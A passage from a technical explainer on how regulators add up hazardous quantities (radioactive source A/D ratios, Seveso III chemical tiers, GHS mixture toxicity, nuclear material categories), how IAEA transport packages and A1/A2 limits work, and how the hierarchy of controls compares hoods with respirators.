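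| Nuclear material in the US | Grams of plutonium and uranium isotopes | One site, or adjoining sites of one licence holder | Nuclear material category |

### Sources behind one barrier

For radioactive sources, the fractions are A/D ratios, in which the D value is the activity that makes an uncontrolled source dangerous. The IAEA formula totals the activity of each radionuclide, divides it by that radionuclide's D value, and adds the results:

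Aggregate A/D = Σₙ (Σᵢ *A*ᵢ,ₙ) / *D*ₙ

Here *A*ᵢ,ₙ is the activity of source *i* of radionuclide *n*, and *D*ₙ is the D value of that radionuclide. The regulator then uses the total to assign a category, as for a single source. In its 2005 guide, the IAEA wrote only that a regulator "may wish to" add up sources this way, but the 2019 security guide advises regulators to require it.

The IAEA's example is a hospital that keeps 140 sources for brachytherapy in one secure room:

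| Radionuclide | Sources | Activity of each (TBq) | D value (TBq) | Ratio for one source | Ratio for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radium-226 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 2.5 |
| Caesium-137 | 30 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Iridium-192 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 2.75 | 27.5 |

The total is 2.5 + 6 + 27.5 = 36, which puts the room in Category 2 and gives it security level B by default. Each radium or caesium source would be in Category 4 by its own ratio, and each iridium source would be in Category 3. Most of the total comes from the iridium, which loses half its activity in about 74 days. If the hospital stopped replacing the iridium sources and the regulator allowed for decay, the total would fall below 10, the lower limit of Category 2, after about ten months.

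The hospital adds these sources together because a thief could reach all of them through one entrance. The IAEA's test is whether breaching a common physical barrier, such as a locked storeroom door, would give access to the material. The US federal rule, *Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2 Quantities of Radioactive Material* (eCFR, 2013), uses almost the same test but divides by the Category 2 threshold instead of the D value. The hospital's total would then be 3.6, and any total of 1 or more brings the holder under the rule.

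The test is harder to apply when one barrier is inside another. *Radionuclides of Concern*, guidance from North Carolina's health department that predates the current federal rule, treats sources in a locked safe separately from those elsewhere in the same locked room. In its example, three sources outside the safes are at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 of their thresholds. These fractions add up to 1.7, so the holder needs increased controls. One safe contains two iridium sources with a combined fraction of 0.75, which need no increased controls while the safe is locked.

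If staff open the safe while the room is open, the iridium counts together with the other sources and the total rises to 2.45. The guidance therefore advises holders to calculate one total for when they are using sources and another for storage, and to protect each location according to the larger total.

### Chemical sites in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III after an Italian town contaminated by a chemical accident in 1976, applies to sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. Upper-tier sites have heavier duties than lower-tier sites. An operator counts the largest quantity likely to be present at any one time, so reducing stocks before an inspection does not lower the count.

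For chemicals in the most severe category of acute toxicity, the European Union sets thresholds of 5 tonnes for the lower tier and 20 tonnes for the upper tier. For those in Category 2, the thresholds are 50 and 200 tonnes. Suppose a site holds 3 tonnes of a Category 1 poison and 25 tonnes of a Category 2 poison, which are 60% and 50% of the lower-tier thresholds:

- Lower tier: 3/5 + 25/50 = 1.1
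- Upper tier: 3/20 + 25/200 = 0.275

The site belongs in the lower tier, although neither chemical would put it there alone.

The operator makes this calculation three times, for health, physical and environmental hazards. If the second chemical were a flammable liquid at 50% of its threshold, with no toxic or environmental classification, the health sum would be 0.6 and the physical sum 0.5, so the site would fall outside the directive. Separate sums make some sense because a toxic cloud and a fire are different accidents, but a fire can also rupture a tank holding the toxic chemical. A chemical that is both toxic and flammable counts towards both sums, each time using its lowest threshold for that type of hazard.

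Operators may leave out a substance if they hold no more than 2% of its threshold and it is located where it could not start a major accident elsewhere on the site. For the Category 1 poison, 2% is 100 kilograms. Guidance on the website of Hungary's disaster management authority, katasztrofavedelem.hu, applies the exclusion to each hazard separately. If the amount held is more than 2% of a substance's toxicity threshold but not of its flammability threshold, and the substance meets the location condition, it counts only towards the health sum.

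The exclusion spares operators from counting every bottle in a laboratory. But if a site held fifty different poisons, each at exactly 2% of its threshold, the fractions would add up to 1, and the operator could leave out all of them. The condition about location does not fully solve this, because it concerns whether a small stock could start an accident, and a stock that could not might still worsen one that began elsewhere.

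### Ingredients of a mixture

The GHS applies the same arithmetic inside a single container. If nobody has tested a mixture for acute toxicity, the classifier can estimate it from the ingredients:

100/ATEₘᵢₓ = *C*₁/ATE₁ + *C*₂/ATE₂ + …

*C* is an ingredient's percentage of the mixture, and ATE is its acute toxicity estimate, usually the LD50. Suppose a manufacturer blends the two powders described earlier, using 40% of the powder with an oral LD50 of 200 mg/kg, 45% of the powder with an LD50 of 310 mg/kg, and 15% harmless filler. The sum is 40/200 + 45/310 = 0.345, so the mixture's estimate is 100/0.345, or about 290 mg/kg. That is below the Category 3 limit of 300 mg/kg, so the label must say "Toxic if swallowed".

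Neither powder would have this effect alone. The first would have to make up two thirds of the mixture, and the second is too weak to reach Category 3 even when pure. The second powder still counts toward the total, whereas a site operator adding up Seveso quantities leaves out any substance outside the listed categories.

Classifiers normally ignore ingredients below 1% in this calculation, unless they have reason to think a smaller amount matters. If more than 10% of the mixture has unknown toxicity, they replace the 100 in the formula with 100 minus the unknown percentage. This in effect assumes that the unknown ingredients are, on average, as toxic as the known ones.

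For cancer, however, the classifier does not add ingredients together. A mixture counts as a Category 1 carcinogen if any single Category 1 ingredient makes up at least 0.1% of it. A mixture containing three known carcinogens at 0.09% each would therefore not get that classification, although together they make up 0.27% of it. The additivity formula does not work here because carcinogens have no equivalent of the LD50 to put in it.

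These cut-offs also affect the Seveso calculation, because the European Union treats a mixture like a pure substance as long as it stays within the concentration limits for its classification. The operator counts the whole weight of a diluted poison, including the water, until the mixture is dilute enough to lose its classification. The operator then counts none of it, even though the site holds as much poison as before.

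### Plutonium and uranium held together

US rules combine different kinds of nuclear material in one equation. A holder has a Category I quantity if

grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium) ≥ 5,000

The uranium-235 counts only if the uranium is enriched to 20% or more. The factor of 2.5 comes from the Category I thresholds, which are 5 kilograms for uranium-235 and 2 kilograms each for uranium-233 and plutonium. Dividing both sides of the equation by 5,000 turns it back into a sum of fractions. A laboratory with 3 kilograms of uranium-235 and 1 kilogram of plutonium has 60% of one threshold and 50% of the other. Either material alone would be in Category II, but the equation gives a combined total of 5,500 grams, which puts them in Category I.

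For Category II, the thresholds are 1 kilogram and 500 grams, so the factor is 2. No quantity of uranium enriched to less than 20%, which includes HALEU, counts toward the Category I total. The dispute over whether large amounts of HALEU belong in Category I therefore also affects how much protection a mixed store needs.

A site that has to follow the IAEA recommendations for both nuclear material and radioactive sources does not add the two sets of categories together. Holdings just below a threshold on each scale do not combine to cross either one. This is reasonable because a caesium source does not help anyone build a nuclear explosive, although the same thief might take both materials.

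### Where the counting stops

A holder should add up items over the area in which they could cause harm together. A fire can spread across a chemical works, so the operator adds up the quantities on the whole site. A hospital adds up only the radioactive sources behind the same locked door, because a thief would have to get through each door separately.

Ownership fits this principle less well. According to the text reproduced by LawPlayer, a Seveso establishment is the whole location under the control of one operator. If two neighbouring companies each hold 3 tonnes of the Category 1 poison, each has a sum of 0.6 and falls outside the directive. If one buys the other and runs both sites as a single location, the sum becomes 1.2 and the directive applies, although the poison has not moved. The directive separately requires authorities to look for sites whose closeness could make an accident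 worse, but that duty covers only sites already in one of the tiers.

American officials have disagreed about whether to add up radioactive sources behind each barrier or across a whole facility. Suppose a hospital has three locked storerooms, each with a total A/D ratio of 6. Each room alone is in Category 3, but the hospital's total of 18 is in Category 2. In 2019, GAO recommended extra security where certain Category 3 sources at one facility add up to a Category 1 or 2 quantity. NRC's *Response to 2019 GAO Materials Security Audit* records that the agency's staff disagreed and thought GAO's report relied on faulty assumptions about the risk and consequences of a dirty bomb.

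Counting by barrier works well against an outside thief with little time, because a second locked room would delay the thief. It works less well against an employee with keys to all three rooms, who could remove sources over several weeks. Counting across the whole facility would cover this employee, but it would also require extra security at hospitals that had deliberately separated their stocks. A regulator could keep the barrier test for locks and alarms and use the facility total to decide who needs a background check.

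Portable equipment has no fixed boundary. NRC's *Category 3 Source Security and Accountability Re-Evaluation* mentions a review, sent to Congress in December 2016, of how the definition of aggregation applies to sources used to survey boreholes. Crews move these sources from a store to a truck and then to a drilling site, so the barriers around them, and the other sources behind the same barriers, can change several times a day.

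### Harms that do not add up

A sum of fractions is accurate only if harm rises in proportion to quantity and the items cause harm in the same way. Dioxins nearly meet these conditions, because they act on the body by the same mechanism. Under Seveso III, operators multiply the quantity of each dioxin by a toxicity factor from the World Health Organization. The factor is 1 for the most toxic and 0.0003 for one of the least toxic, so 1 kilogram of the first counts as much as 3.3 tonnes of the second.

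Radionuclides fit the assumption less well. One radionuclide's D value may depend on the dose to the bone marrow and another's on the dose to the thyroid. Half a D value of each gives a total of 1 even if neither organ would receive a harmful dose, so the formula is cautious in such cases.

With chemicals, adding can instead understate the hazard. Isopropyl alcohol greatly increases the liver damage that carbon tetrachloride causes, so the two together are more dangerous than their separate toxicities suggest. Under the GHS, classifiers should take known interactions into account, but the additivity formula has no term for them.

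The cost of contamination does not rise in proportion to activity either. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* describes a May 2019 accident at a Seattle medical centre, where a contractor working on an irradiator breached a caesium source. About 1.25 curies (0.046 TBq) escaped, a Category 4 quantity less than half the D value. The caesium spread through the ventilation and lift shafts, closed the building until April 2021 and displaced more than 200 researchers and laboratory staff. The total cost was an estimated $156 million.

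GAO also cites Sandia National Laboratories estimates that put losses from a dirty bomb containing a Category 1 or Category 3 quantity at $24 billion to $30 billion. A Category 1 quantity has at least a hundred times the A/D ratio of a Category 3 quantity, so if losses were proportional to the ratio, they would differ at least a hundredfold. Much of the cost comes from closing buildings and moving people, which may be necessary even after a small release. Two small leaks in separate buildings could therefore cost more than one leak of the same total activity, but an aggregate A/D ratio does not measure this difference.

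### Small sources and national registers

Aggregation also requires someone to know about all the items. The IAEA asks for national registers to include at least Category 1 and 2 sources and suggests that regulators consider adding Category 3. The American tracking system covers only Categories 1 and 2, and each source is categorized by its own activity, so none of the 140 sources in the IAEA's hospital example would appear in it, although together they make a Category 2 quantity. The hospital would have to add them up itself and apply the security rule, and an inspector could check its inventory.

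US government auditors found that someone could accumulate smaller quantities of radioactive material into a more dangerous total without the licensing system detecting it. But the NRC's commissioners decided against adding Category 3 sources to the tracking system or imposing security requirements to prevent their aggregation, according to the NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Actions to Address Priority Open U.S. Government Accountability*. They instead asked staff to draft a narrower rule on checking buyers' licences.

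That rule would also have allowed certain devices containing Category 3 quantities to be transferred only to buyers with a specific licence, which a regulator grants to a named applicant. In March 2024 the commissioners wrote that they were "unable to reach a decision", so the proposal failed. The NRC formally ended the work on 2 April 2024.

The NRC relies on other measures. Before licensing an unknown applicant, federal or state regulators visit the site and work through a checklist. In July 2022 the NRC reminded manufacturers and distributors how to recognize fraudulent licences and that they could ask the regulator to confirm a buyer's licence. This confirmation is mandatory for Category 1 and 2 transfers, and the seller can get it from the regulator or through the NRC's verification system. The NRC also planned to test QR codes and digital tokens on its documents by the end of fiscal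 year 2025. These measures make false licences harder to use, but they do not give regulators a running total of Category 3 sources.

The NRC defends its position by citing a task force of experts from 14 federal agencies and one state organization, which found that agencies were already addressing any significant gaps in source security. The NRC bases its security policy on health effects, not economic damage, which weakens its case against GAO. GAO is concerned largely with the cost of contamination, and a finding that current rules prevent severe injuries does not resolve that concern.

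The disagreement was still unresolved in June 2026. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reported to the NRC's chairman that the agency had implemented none of GAO's priority recommendations since May 2025. It also repeated that Congress should consider directing the NRC to update its security measures for Category 3 material.

The NRC's April 2026 proposal to relax security for Category 1 and 2 material leaves the barrier test unchanged. A separate proposal in May (NRC, 2026) would let companies with portable gauges and some other devices register, pay a fee and certify that they understand the conditions instead of applying for a specific licence. The NRC's summary of the main changes does not include a new licence check for Category 3 transfers. Public comments on the May proposal closed on 2 July 2026.

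## Transport packages and the A1 and A2 activity limits

When a radioactive source leaves a hospital on a lorry, it no longer has the building's walls, locks and alarms around it, so most of the protection has to come from the container. The IAEA's *Regulations for the Safe Transport of Radioactive Material* (2025), known as SSR-6, grade containers by the accidents they can survive and set a separate activity limit on the contents for each radionuclide. The regulations do not bind states on their own, but many countries have written them into national law.

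The IAEA distinguishes three levels of severity in transport conditions: routine transport, in which nothing goes wrong; normal transport, which includes minor mishaps; and accidents. A box holding a tiny quantity of radioactive material needs to survive only routine transport, while a cask of used reactor fuel has to survive a crash and a fire.

### How the Q system sets the limits

A1 and A2 are the maximum activities that a Type A package, the standard package for moderate quantities, may contain. A1 applies to "special form" material, which is either a solid that does not disperse or a sealed capsule, and which must pass tests that include a 9-metre drop and ten minutes at 800 °C. A2 applies to everything else, such as powders, liquids and gases.

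The IAEA calculates both values with a model called the Q system, which the IAEA (2022) covers in SSG-26, its guide to the previous edition of the regulations. The model assumes that a severe accident has broken open a Type A package and that someone is nearby for 30 minutes. It then asks how much activity would give that person a reference dose by each of five routes. Doses are in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that allows for the biological effects of different kinds of radiation. Louis (2024), in *Update of the Q System to Derive the A1/A2 Basic Values*, written for an IAEA working group, sets out the assumptions:

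| Value | Route | Main assumptions | Reference dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA | Gamma and X-rays from outside the body | 1 metre away for 30 minutes | 50 mSv to the whole body |
| QB | Beta particles from outside the body | 1 metre away for 30 minutes | 500 mSv to the skin |
| QC | Breathing in material | The person inhales a millionth of the contents | 50 mSv to the whole body |
| QD | Contaminated skin | 1% of the contents spreads over a square metre, and a tenth of that contamination level stays on the hands for 5 hours | 500 mSv to the skin |
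| QE | Standing in a radioactive noble gas | All the gas escapes into a 300-cubic-metre room | 50 mSv to the whole body or 500 mSv to the skin |

A1 is the lower of QA and QB, because special form material should not spread. A2 is the lowest of all the applicable values. The whole-body reference dose is 50 mSv, which was the annual limit for radiation workers when the IAEA devised the system. The agency considered it acceptable for a bystander to receive that dose once in a lifetime.

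Cobalt-60, for example, releases two gamma photons per decay, and in Louis's figures each photon gives a person one metre away an average of about 3.15 × 10⁻¹⁷ sieverts. One terabecquerel produces 1.8 × 10¹⁵ decays in 30 minutes, which gives a total dose of about 113 mSv. The activity that gives 50 mSv is therefore 50/113, or 0.44 TBq, which the IAEA rounds to 0.4. No other exposure route gives a lower limit, so A1 and A2 are both 0.4 TBq. Cobalt-60's D value, which allows for closer and longer contact, is 0.03 TBq.

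Americium-241 mainly emits alpha particles, which cannot get through a capsule but do great damage inside the lungs. In the 2018 edition, its A1 is 10 TBq and its A2 is 0.001 TBq. Inhaling a millionth of the A2 activity, or 1,000 becquerels, gives a dose close to the reference level.

The factor of 10,000 between the two americium limits is a convention. The original Q system had no suitable way to calculate the external dose from alpha emitters, so the IAEA set the limit for these emitters at 10,000 times the inhalation value, a factor Louis calls arbitrary. The working group replaced the factor with a calculation of the neutrons and gamma rays that alpha particles can produce, which raised the proposed A1 for americium-241 to 40 TBq. That is also the arbitrary ceiling for any A value that is not unlimited.

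Considering only the most restrictive route can underestimate the total dose, because someone beside a burst package could inhale dust, get it on their hands and receive gamma rays at the same time. The IAEA's guide dismissed this problem on the ground that it affected relatively few radionuclides. The working group found that adding the doses from the routes together would change A2 values significantly, but left the sum out of its proposal.

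### Two shipments and a mixed one

The hospital cobalt source described earlier has an activity of 56 TBq, which is 140 times its A1 value, so even as a special form capsule it needs a Type B package. This type of package must withstand a severe accident.

Suppose a company ships 0.5 TBq of americium-241 in a special form capsule. That is 5% of the 2018 A1 value, so a Type A package is enough. The same activity as loose powder would be 500 times A2 and would need a Type B package. The working group's proposed values would not change either result. The package requirements differ only because of the material's physical form.

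For mixed contents, the IAEA uses a sum of fractions like those for stored sources. A Type A package may hold a mixture if

Σᵢ *B*ᵢ/A1ᵢ + Σⱼ *C*ⱼ/A2ⱼ ≤ 1

where *B*ᵢ is the activity of each radionuclide in special form and *C*ⱼ the activity of each one in any other form. A package with 0.2 TBq of cobalt-60 in a special form capsule and 0.0004 TBq of americium powder has a sum of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so it qualifies. Another 0.0002 TBq of the powder would raise the total to 1.1 under the 2018 values.

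A sender who has no relevant data on the contents must use an A2 value of 0.00008 TBq, less than a tenth of the value for plutonium-239. COSHH Essentials, by contrast, treats missing data leniently. The transport rule gives the sender a reason to find out what is in the package, because better information usually permits a larger shipment.

### Package types and their tests

The regulations have five main types of package:

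| Package | Contents | Main tests | Condition afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excepted | For most solids, up to a thousandth of A1 or A2 | No mishap or accident tests | Must retain the contents in routine transport |
| Industrial | Ores, low-activity waste and contaminated objects | None for the lowest grade; more for the higher grades | Higher grades must not lose or disperse the contents |
| Type A | Up to A1 or A2 | Water spray, drop, stacking and a falling bar | No loss or dispersal, and little increase in surface dose rate |
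| Type B | As listed in a certificate | Type A tests, plus severe drops, fire and immersion | After the accident tests, loses no more than A2 in a week and gives no more than 10 mSv per hour at 1 metre |
| Type C | As listed in a certificate, for large quantities sent by air | Type A tests, plus crushing, tearing, a longer fire and high-speed impact | Same limits as Type B |

An excepted package may give off no more than 5 microsieverts per hour at its surface. A thousandth of the 2018 A2 value for loose americium powder is one megabecquerel.

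Industrial packages carry dilute material, and the dilution provides much of the protection. In one common group of solid waste, each gram may contain up to a ten-thousandth of A2 on average. This limit is based on the assumption that a person would inhale no more than 10 milligrams of dust after an accident. At the limit, that much dust would contain a millionth of A2, the same amount a person is assumed to inhale from a full Type A package in the Q system.

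Testers first expose a Type A package to an hour of simulated heavy rain. They then drop it from 1.2 metres, or from a lower height if it weighs five tonnes or more. They also load it for 24 hours with at least five times its own weight, and drop a 6-kilogram steel bar onto its weakest part from a height of one metre. Packages for liquids and gases generally have to withstand a 9-metre drop as well. The surface dose rate may usually rise by no more than 20%. *SSR-6 (Rev. 2)* (2025), from the nuclear transport industry association WNTI, reports that this limit has been relaxed for packages that start below 50 microsieverts per hour, whose dose rate may now rise by up to 10 microsieverts per hour.

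The IAEA accepts that a motorway crash followed by a fire may destroy a Type A package, and limits the contents so that the consequences would be tolerable. A Type B package could contain thousands of times A2, so the container has to withstand such an accident.

The accident tests for a Type B package damage the same specimen several times. Most designs must withstand a 9-metre drop onto a flat, unyielding surface and a 1-metre drop onto a steel bar 15 centimetres across. For some light packages with highly radioactive contents, testers instead drop a 500-kilogram steel plate onto the package from 9 metres, in place of the 9-metre drop. They choose the order and angle of the drops to make the package as vulnerable as possible to the next test, which is 30 minutes in a fire of at least 800 °C. They also submerge this specimen or another under 15 metres of water for eight hours. Packages designed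 to carry more than 100,000 times A2 must also withstand an hour under 200 metres of water without the containment rupturing.

After the tests for accident conditions, a Type B package may lose up to A2 in a week, which is as much dispersible material as a Type A package can hold. The limits on what could escape are therefore similar for the two types, although a Type B package may contain far more. After the milder tests for normal transport, a Type B package may lose only a millionth of A2 per hour.

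Air transport has an extra limit because aircraft crash at higher speeds. A Type B package may carry up to 3,000 times A2 of most dispersible material by air, which is 3 TBq for americium powder under the 2018 A2 value. Larger amounts need a Type C package. In the Type C tests, one specimen goes through the 9-metre drop, the crushing plate, a pointed steel probe and a 60-minute fire. The same specimen or another hits a hard target at 90 metres per second (324 kilometres per hour). The design must also withstand the 200-metre immersion and still meet its limits if the package is buried, which slows the escape of its heat.

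### Why a certificate lists the contents

Even if a Type B package design passes these tests, a national authority certifies it only for specified contents. The sender may not load a different radionuclide, or the same one in a different physical or chemical form.

One reason is that used reactor fuel heats its cask from within, so a cask that survives the fire test with cool contents might fail with hot ones. The IAEA requires the assessment to include the most heat the contents can generate. It also limits the temperature of surfaces people can touch to 50 °C, or 85 °C when the sender has sole use of the vehicle.

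The shielding a package needs also depends on its contents. A thin steel wall stops alpha particles from americium, but shielding against cobalt's gamma rays takes thick, dense metal. A package must therefore meet the limit of 10 mSv per hour after an accident when carrying the maximum radioactive contents its design allows.

For uranium and plutonium, the designer must also show that no chain reaction can start. The risk depends on the mass, enrichment and shape of the material, and on whether water gets in, since water slows neutrons and can make a reaction more likely. If a relevant property is unknown, the designer must assume the most dangerous value consistent with what is known.

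Packages that are safe separately could also sustain a chain reaction when placed together. The designer finds a number *N* such that neither 5*N* undamaged packages nor 2*N* packages that have been through the accident tests can sustain one. If 150 undamaged packages or 40 damaged ones are safe, *N* is 20, the smaller of 150/5 and 40/2. Each package then gets a criticality safety index of 50/*N*, or 2.5 in this example, and carriers limit the total index in a vehicle.

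Different companies can use a certified design for years without repeating the drop tests, provided each load matches the certificate and each package passes its checks. Many Type B designs need approval only from the country of origin. Designs that depart from some standard conditions, and most designs for material that can sustain a chain reaction, need approval from every country on the route. An ordinary Type A package needs no certificate, but the sender must be able to show an inspector evidence that the design complies.

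### Accidents beyond the tests

According to a notice about the new edition published on Certifico, an Italian regulatory information site, no transport incident in more than 60 years has caused a significant radiological hazard to people or the environment. This is strong evidence about ordinary transport and common accidents, but weaker evidence about the most severe accidents, because very few packages have been in a long fire or a high-speed crash.

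Critics object that real accidents can exceed the tests. A package dropped from 9 metres lands at about 48 kilometres per hour, much slower than a train or lorry can travel. The fire test lasts half an hour, whereas a freight train fire in a Baltimore tunnel in 2001 took days to extinguish. The regulations also let designers rely on scale models, earlier tests or calculations instead of a full-size prototype, so the evidence for a design may not include a full-scale crash.

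The usual reply is that speed alone is a poor measure of severity. The test surface barely gives way, so the package absorbs nearly all the impact energy, while in a real crash the ground, the vehicle and whatever it hits absorb much of it. In 1984 the British electricity industry ran a train into a used fuel flask at about 160 kilometres per hour, and the flask lost almost none of its internal pressure. The demonstration covered only one design and one collision, and no severe fire followed.

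This reply is convincing for most collisions but less so for fires, since a longer fire delivers more heat. A heavy cask warms slowly and may have a large margin beyond 30 minutes, but the margin depends on its seals, its insulation and the heat from its contents. The IAEA doubled the length of the fire test for Type C packages. The standard tests are better understood as a demanding benchmark than as the worst possible accident, and the regulations also require emergency plans in case a package fails.

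### The recalculated values

The A1 and A2 values did not change from 1996 until the 2025 edition. The working group, which first met in 2013, found outdated data, undocumented assumptions and some values it could not reproduce. Its proposal lowers 8.7% of A1 values and 18.5% of A2 values, and raises many others. Both values for cobalt-60 stay at 0.4 TBq, while the A2 value for caesium-137 falls from 0.6 to 0.5 TBq.

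Some changes are much larger, such as the one for lead-212, whose proposed A2 value is 0.0009 TBq, down from 0.2 TBq. The drop is mainly because the new method counts the skin dose from alpha particles emitted by its decay products. A 0.01 TBq shipment in ordinary form, now a twentieth of the limit, would be about eleven times the new limit and would need a Type B package instead of a Type A. The working group expected that hospitals would need time to adapt to larger, more complex packages, and that manufacturers would have to develop small Type B designs for medical use.

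A new A2 value can also change what a package must achieve, because the regulations express permitted leakage as a multiple of A2. The previous edition allowed a Type B package to lose 10 times A2 of krypton-85, or 100 TBq, in the week after an accident. The working group proposed doubling the gas's A2 from 10 to 20 TBq, which would have doubled the permitted leak. It recommended replacing the multiple with a fixed limit of 100 TBq, and the 2025 edition does so. For most other radionuclides, the limit is still a multiple of A2, so a revised estimate of the hazard automatically tightens or loosens the standard for the package.

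WNTI reports that the 2025 edition makes many changes to the A1 and A2 values using the updated Q system, with a ten-year transition. The working group had suggested five years. During the transition, two senders could lawfully put identical material in different types of package if one uses the old values and the other uses the new ones.

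## When procedures may stand in for engineered containment

A Type B package protects its contents whether or not the driver is paying attention. An instruction never to leave the package unattended protects them only while someone follows it. Safety specialists rank protective measures with this difference in mind, in an order known as the hierarchy of controls. For the garage where a mechanic leans over an open bath of solvent, the order looks like this:

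| Level | Example in the garage | What has to go right each day |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Buy parts that need no degreasing | Nothing |
| Substitution | Clean with detergent and water | Staff do not go back to the old solvent |
| Engineering | Fit exhaust slots along the rim of the bath | The fan runs and the airflow stays strong enough |
| Administrative | Limit each mechanic's time at the bath | Everyone keeps to the limit |
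| Personal protective equipment | Give the mechanic a respirator | The mechanic wears it, with a good seal and a fresh filter |

Only the top two levels change the hazard. The bottom two depend on what people do each time, so both count here as procedures.

HSE's *Principles of good control practice* ranks controls by reliability, which it says is often linked to effectiveness. An extraction hood might in theory protect as well as a process that releases less vapour, but someone has to maintain the hood, and the worker has to stand and move correctly to benefit from it. A respirator can fail in more ways. The employer must choose one that suits the wearer, who must put it on correctly every time and keep it fitted throughout the exposure. It can also fail without warning, and it protects only the wearer.

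HSE's advice on inspections follows the same ranking. It suggests that an employer might check working methods every week, exhaust ventilation every month and changes to the process every six months.

### When the law accepts a lower measure

Regulation 7 of the British COSHH regulations makes the hierarchy a legal duty. Employers must prevent exposure where reasonably practicable, preferably by substitution. Otherwise they must apply controls in order of priority, starting with the design of the process and equipment. Ventilation and other control at source come next, together with organizational measures such as limiting the number of people exposed. Protective equipment comes last, and is added only where the other measures cannot achieve adequate control. HSE's *Control of substances hazardous to health* (2005) records that the priority list entered the regulations in 2002, when Britain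 implemented a European directive on chemical agents.

In the United States, by contrast, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) general rule on air contaminants, 29 CFR 1910.1000, requires employers to use "administrative or engineering controls" first wherever feasible, and protective equipment only if those are not enough. An employer may therefore meet many exposure limits by shortening shifts at a dusty machine, without first showing that a hood is infeasible. OSHA's respirator standard is stricter and allows respirators when effective engineering controls are not feasible or while the employer is installing those controls.

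OSHA also has separate standards for particular substances, and the one for benzene, which causes leukaemia, spells out the exceptions in more detail:

| Situation | What the benzene standard allows |
|---|---|
| Engineering is infeasible | Respirators, for example during some repairs and vessel cleaning |
| Engineering is not yet in place | Respirators for as long as installation takes |
| Engineering reduces exposure but not to the limit | Respirators on top of the engineering controls |
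| Control equipment has failed | Respirators during the emergency |
| The workplace uses benzene on fewer than 30 days a year | Any mix of controls to reach the limit of 1 part per million (ppm), but engineering and work practices must still reach 10 ppm if feasible |

The last exception limits how much the respirator must reduce exposure. If other controls lower the airborne concentration to 10 ppm, the respirator needs to cut exposure only tenfold. Cost is another reason for the exception, since a permanent exhaust system is expensive for a job that lasts two weeks a year. COSHH Essentials similarly relaxes the control approach for very short tasks.

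### Comparing hoods and respirators

Respirators rank below engineered containment in the hierarchy of controls, but they can have a higher rated protection. OSHA gives each type of respirator an assigned protection factor, the reduction in exposure it expects when the employer has a proper programme of fitting, training and maintenance. The factor is 10 for a half mask, 50 for a full-face mask with filters and 10,000 for some breathing apparatus with its own air supply. HSE credits local exhaust with a tenfold reduction and containment with a hundredfold one.

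Measured exposure reductions from engineering controls are smaller than HSE's figures. Fransman and colleagues gathered 433 efficacy values from 90 publications for *Development and Evaluation of an Exposure Control Efficacy Library* (2008). Average reductions ranged from 43% for general ventilation to 87% for specialized ventilation systems, with wide variation within each type of control. An 87% reduction is a little under eightfold, so neither local exhaust nor enclosure, both of which they studied, reached tenfold on average.

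Protection factors give a numerical basis for substituting one control measure for another. Garrod and Rajan-Sithamparanadarajah (2003), in *Developing COSHH Essentials*, proposed that where the tool's standard advice is impractical, its control bands could indicate how protective a respirator needs to be. The user would then fill in a standard questionnaire to give the supplier the right information. By HSE's figures, a half mask with a protection factor of 10 would replace local exhaust ventilation.

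The replacement is equal only if the worker never takes the mask off. Suppose the mask has a protection factor *F* and the worker wears it for a fraction *w* of the exposure. The average protection is then

effective factor = 1 / (*w*/*F* + 1 − *w*)

For a factor of 10 and a wearing time of 90%, the worker breathes a tenth of the contaminant for nine tenths of the time and all of it for the rest. That adds up to 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.19 of the original exposure, so the effective factor is about 5.3. Stronger equipment helps less than one might expect:

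| Assigned factor | Worn 99% of the time | Worn 90% | Worn 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 34 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10 | 2.0 |

A respirator worn for only 90% of the exposure time can't reduce total exposure more than tenfold, because the worker is unprotected for the remaining tenth. In an eight-hour shift that tenth is 48 minutes, and a worker could easily have the mask off for that long while wiping the lenses or talking to a colleague. A hood that reduced exposure tenfold all day would protect better than a full-face mask with a nominal protection factor of 50 worn 90% of the time.

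The same arithmetic applies to any procedure, such as a rule to close the bath's lid after each use. Like HSE's calculation for short tasks, it assumes that harm builds up with the total dose, so it does not suit a gas that can injure someone within a minute.

### Objections to the hierarchy

One objection is that the formula also applies to machines. A hood that cuts exposure tenfold when running cuts it only 5.3-fold over a shift if the fan is off for a tenth of the time. Poor maintenance may explain the high exposures that Jones and Nicas found at degreasing tanks with local exhaust. A respirator programme in which workers wear half masks 99% of the time would protect them better than a poorly maintained hood.

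The usual reply is that faults in equipment are easier to find and correct. An engineer can measure the airflow at a hood, and one repair restores protection for everyone who uses it. British law generally requires a thorough examination of local exhaust ventilation at least every 14 months. Inspecting a mask doesn't show whether its wearer kept it on. But this argument depends on the inspections taking place, and a small firm that skips them may have little reason to trust its hood more than its masks. A failed fan also exposes everyone in the room at once, while a loose mask exposes only its wearer.

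The hierarchy of controls is also a rule of thumb, and the evidence for it is uneven. Hygienists have measured ventilation many times, but none of the six types of control in the 2008 library was a work rule, a training programme or a respirator. The claim that engineering controls work better than administrative ones therefore rests more on reasoning about human reliability than on direct comparisons. That reasoning is sound for the average workplace, but it can't show which control is better in a particular workplace with a poor hood and good supervision.

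HSE warns against treating some options as automatically good and others as bad, because an effective set of controls is usually a mixture. Controls high in the hierarchy can also create new dangers. An enclosure may trap an explosive mist, and maintaining an exhaust system can mean lifting heavy parts in awkward places. Protective equipment can restrict vision and movement.

If four workers each spend a quarter of the shift at a dusty machine, each receives a quarter of the dose, but the total dose is the same as if one worker had stayed for the whole shift. If the risk rises in proportion to dose, the expected number of illnesses is also the same. Job rotation helps when the substance is harmless below some dose, but for a carcinogen with no known safe dose, it mainly spreads the risk over more people.

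### When two measures multiply

Under British law, protective equipment supplements other controls, so many workers use both a hood and a mask. If each cuts exposure tenfold and both always work, the worker breathes a hundredth of the original amount, because the mask filters air that the hood has already cleaned.

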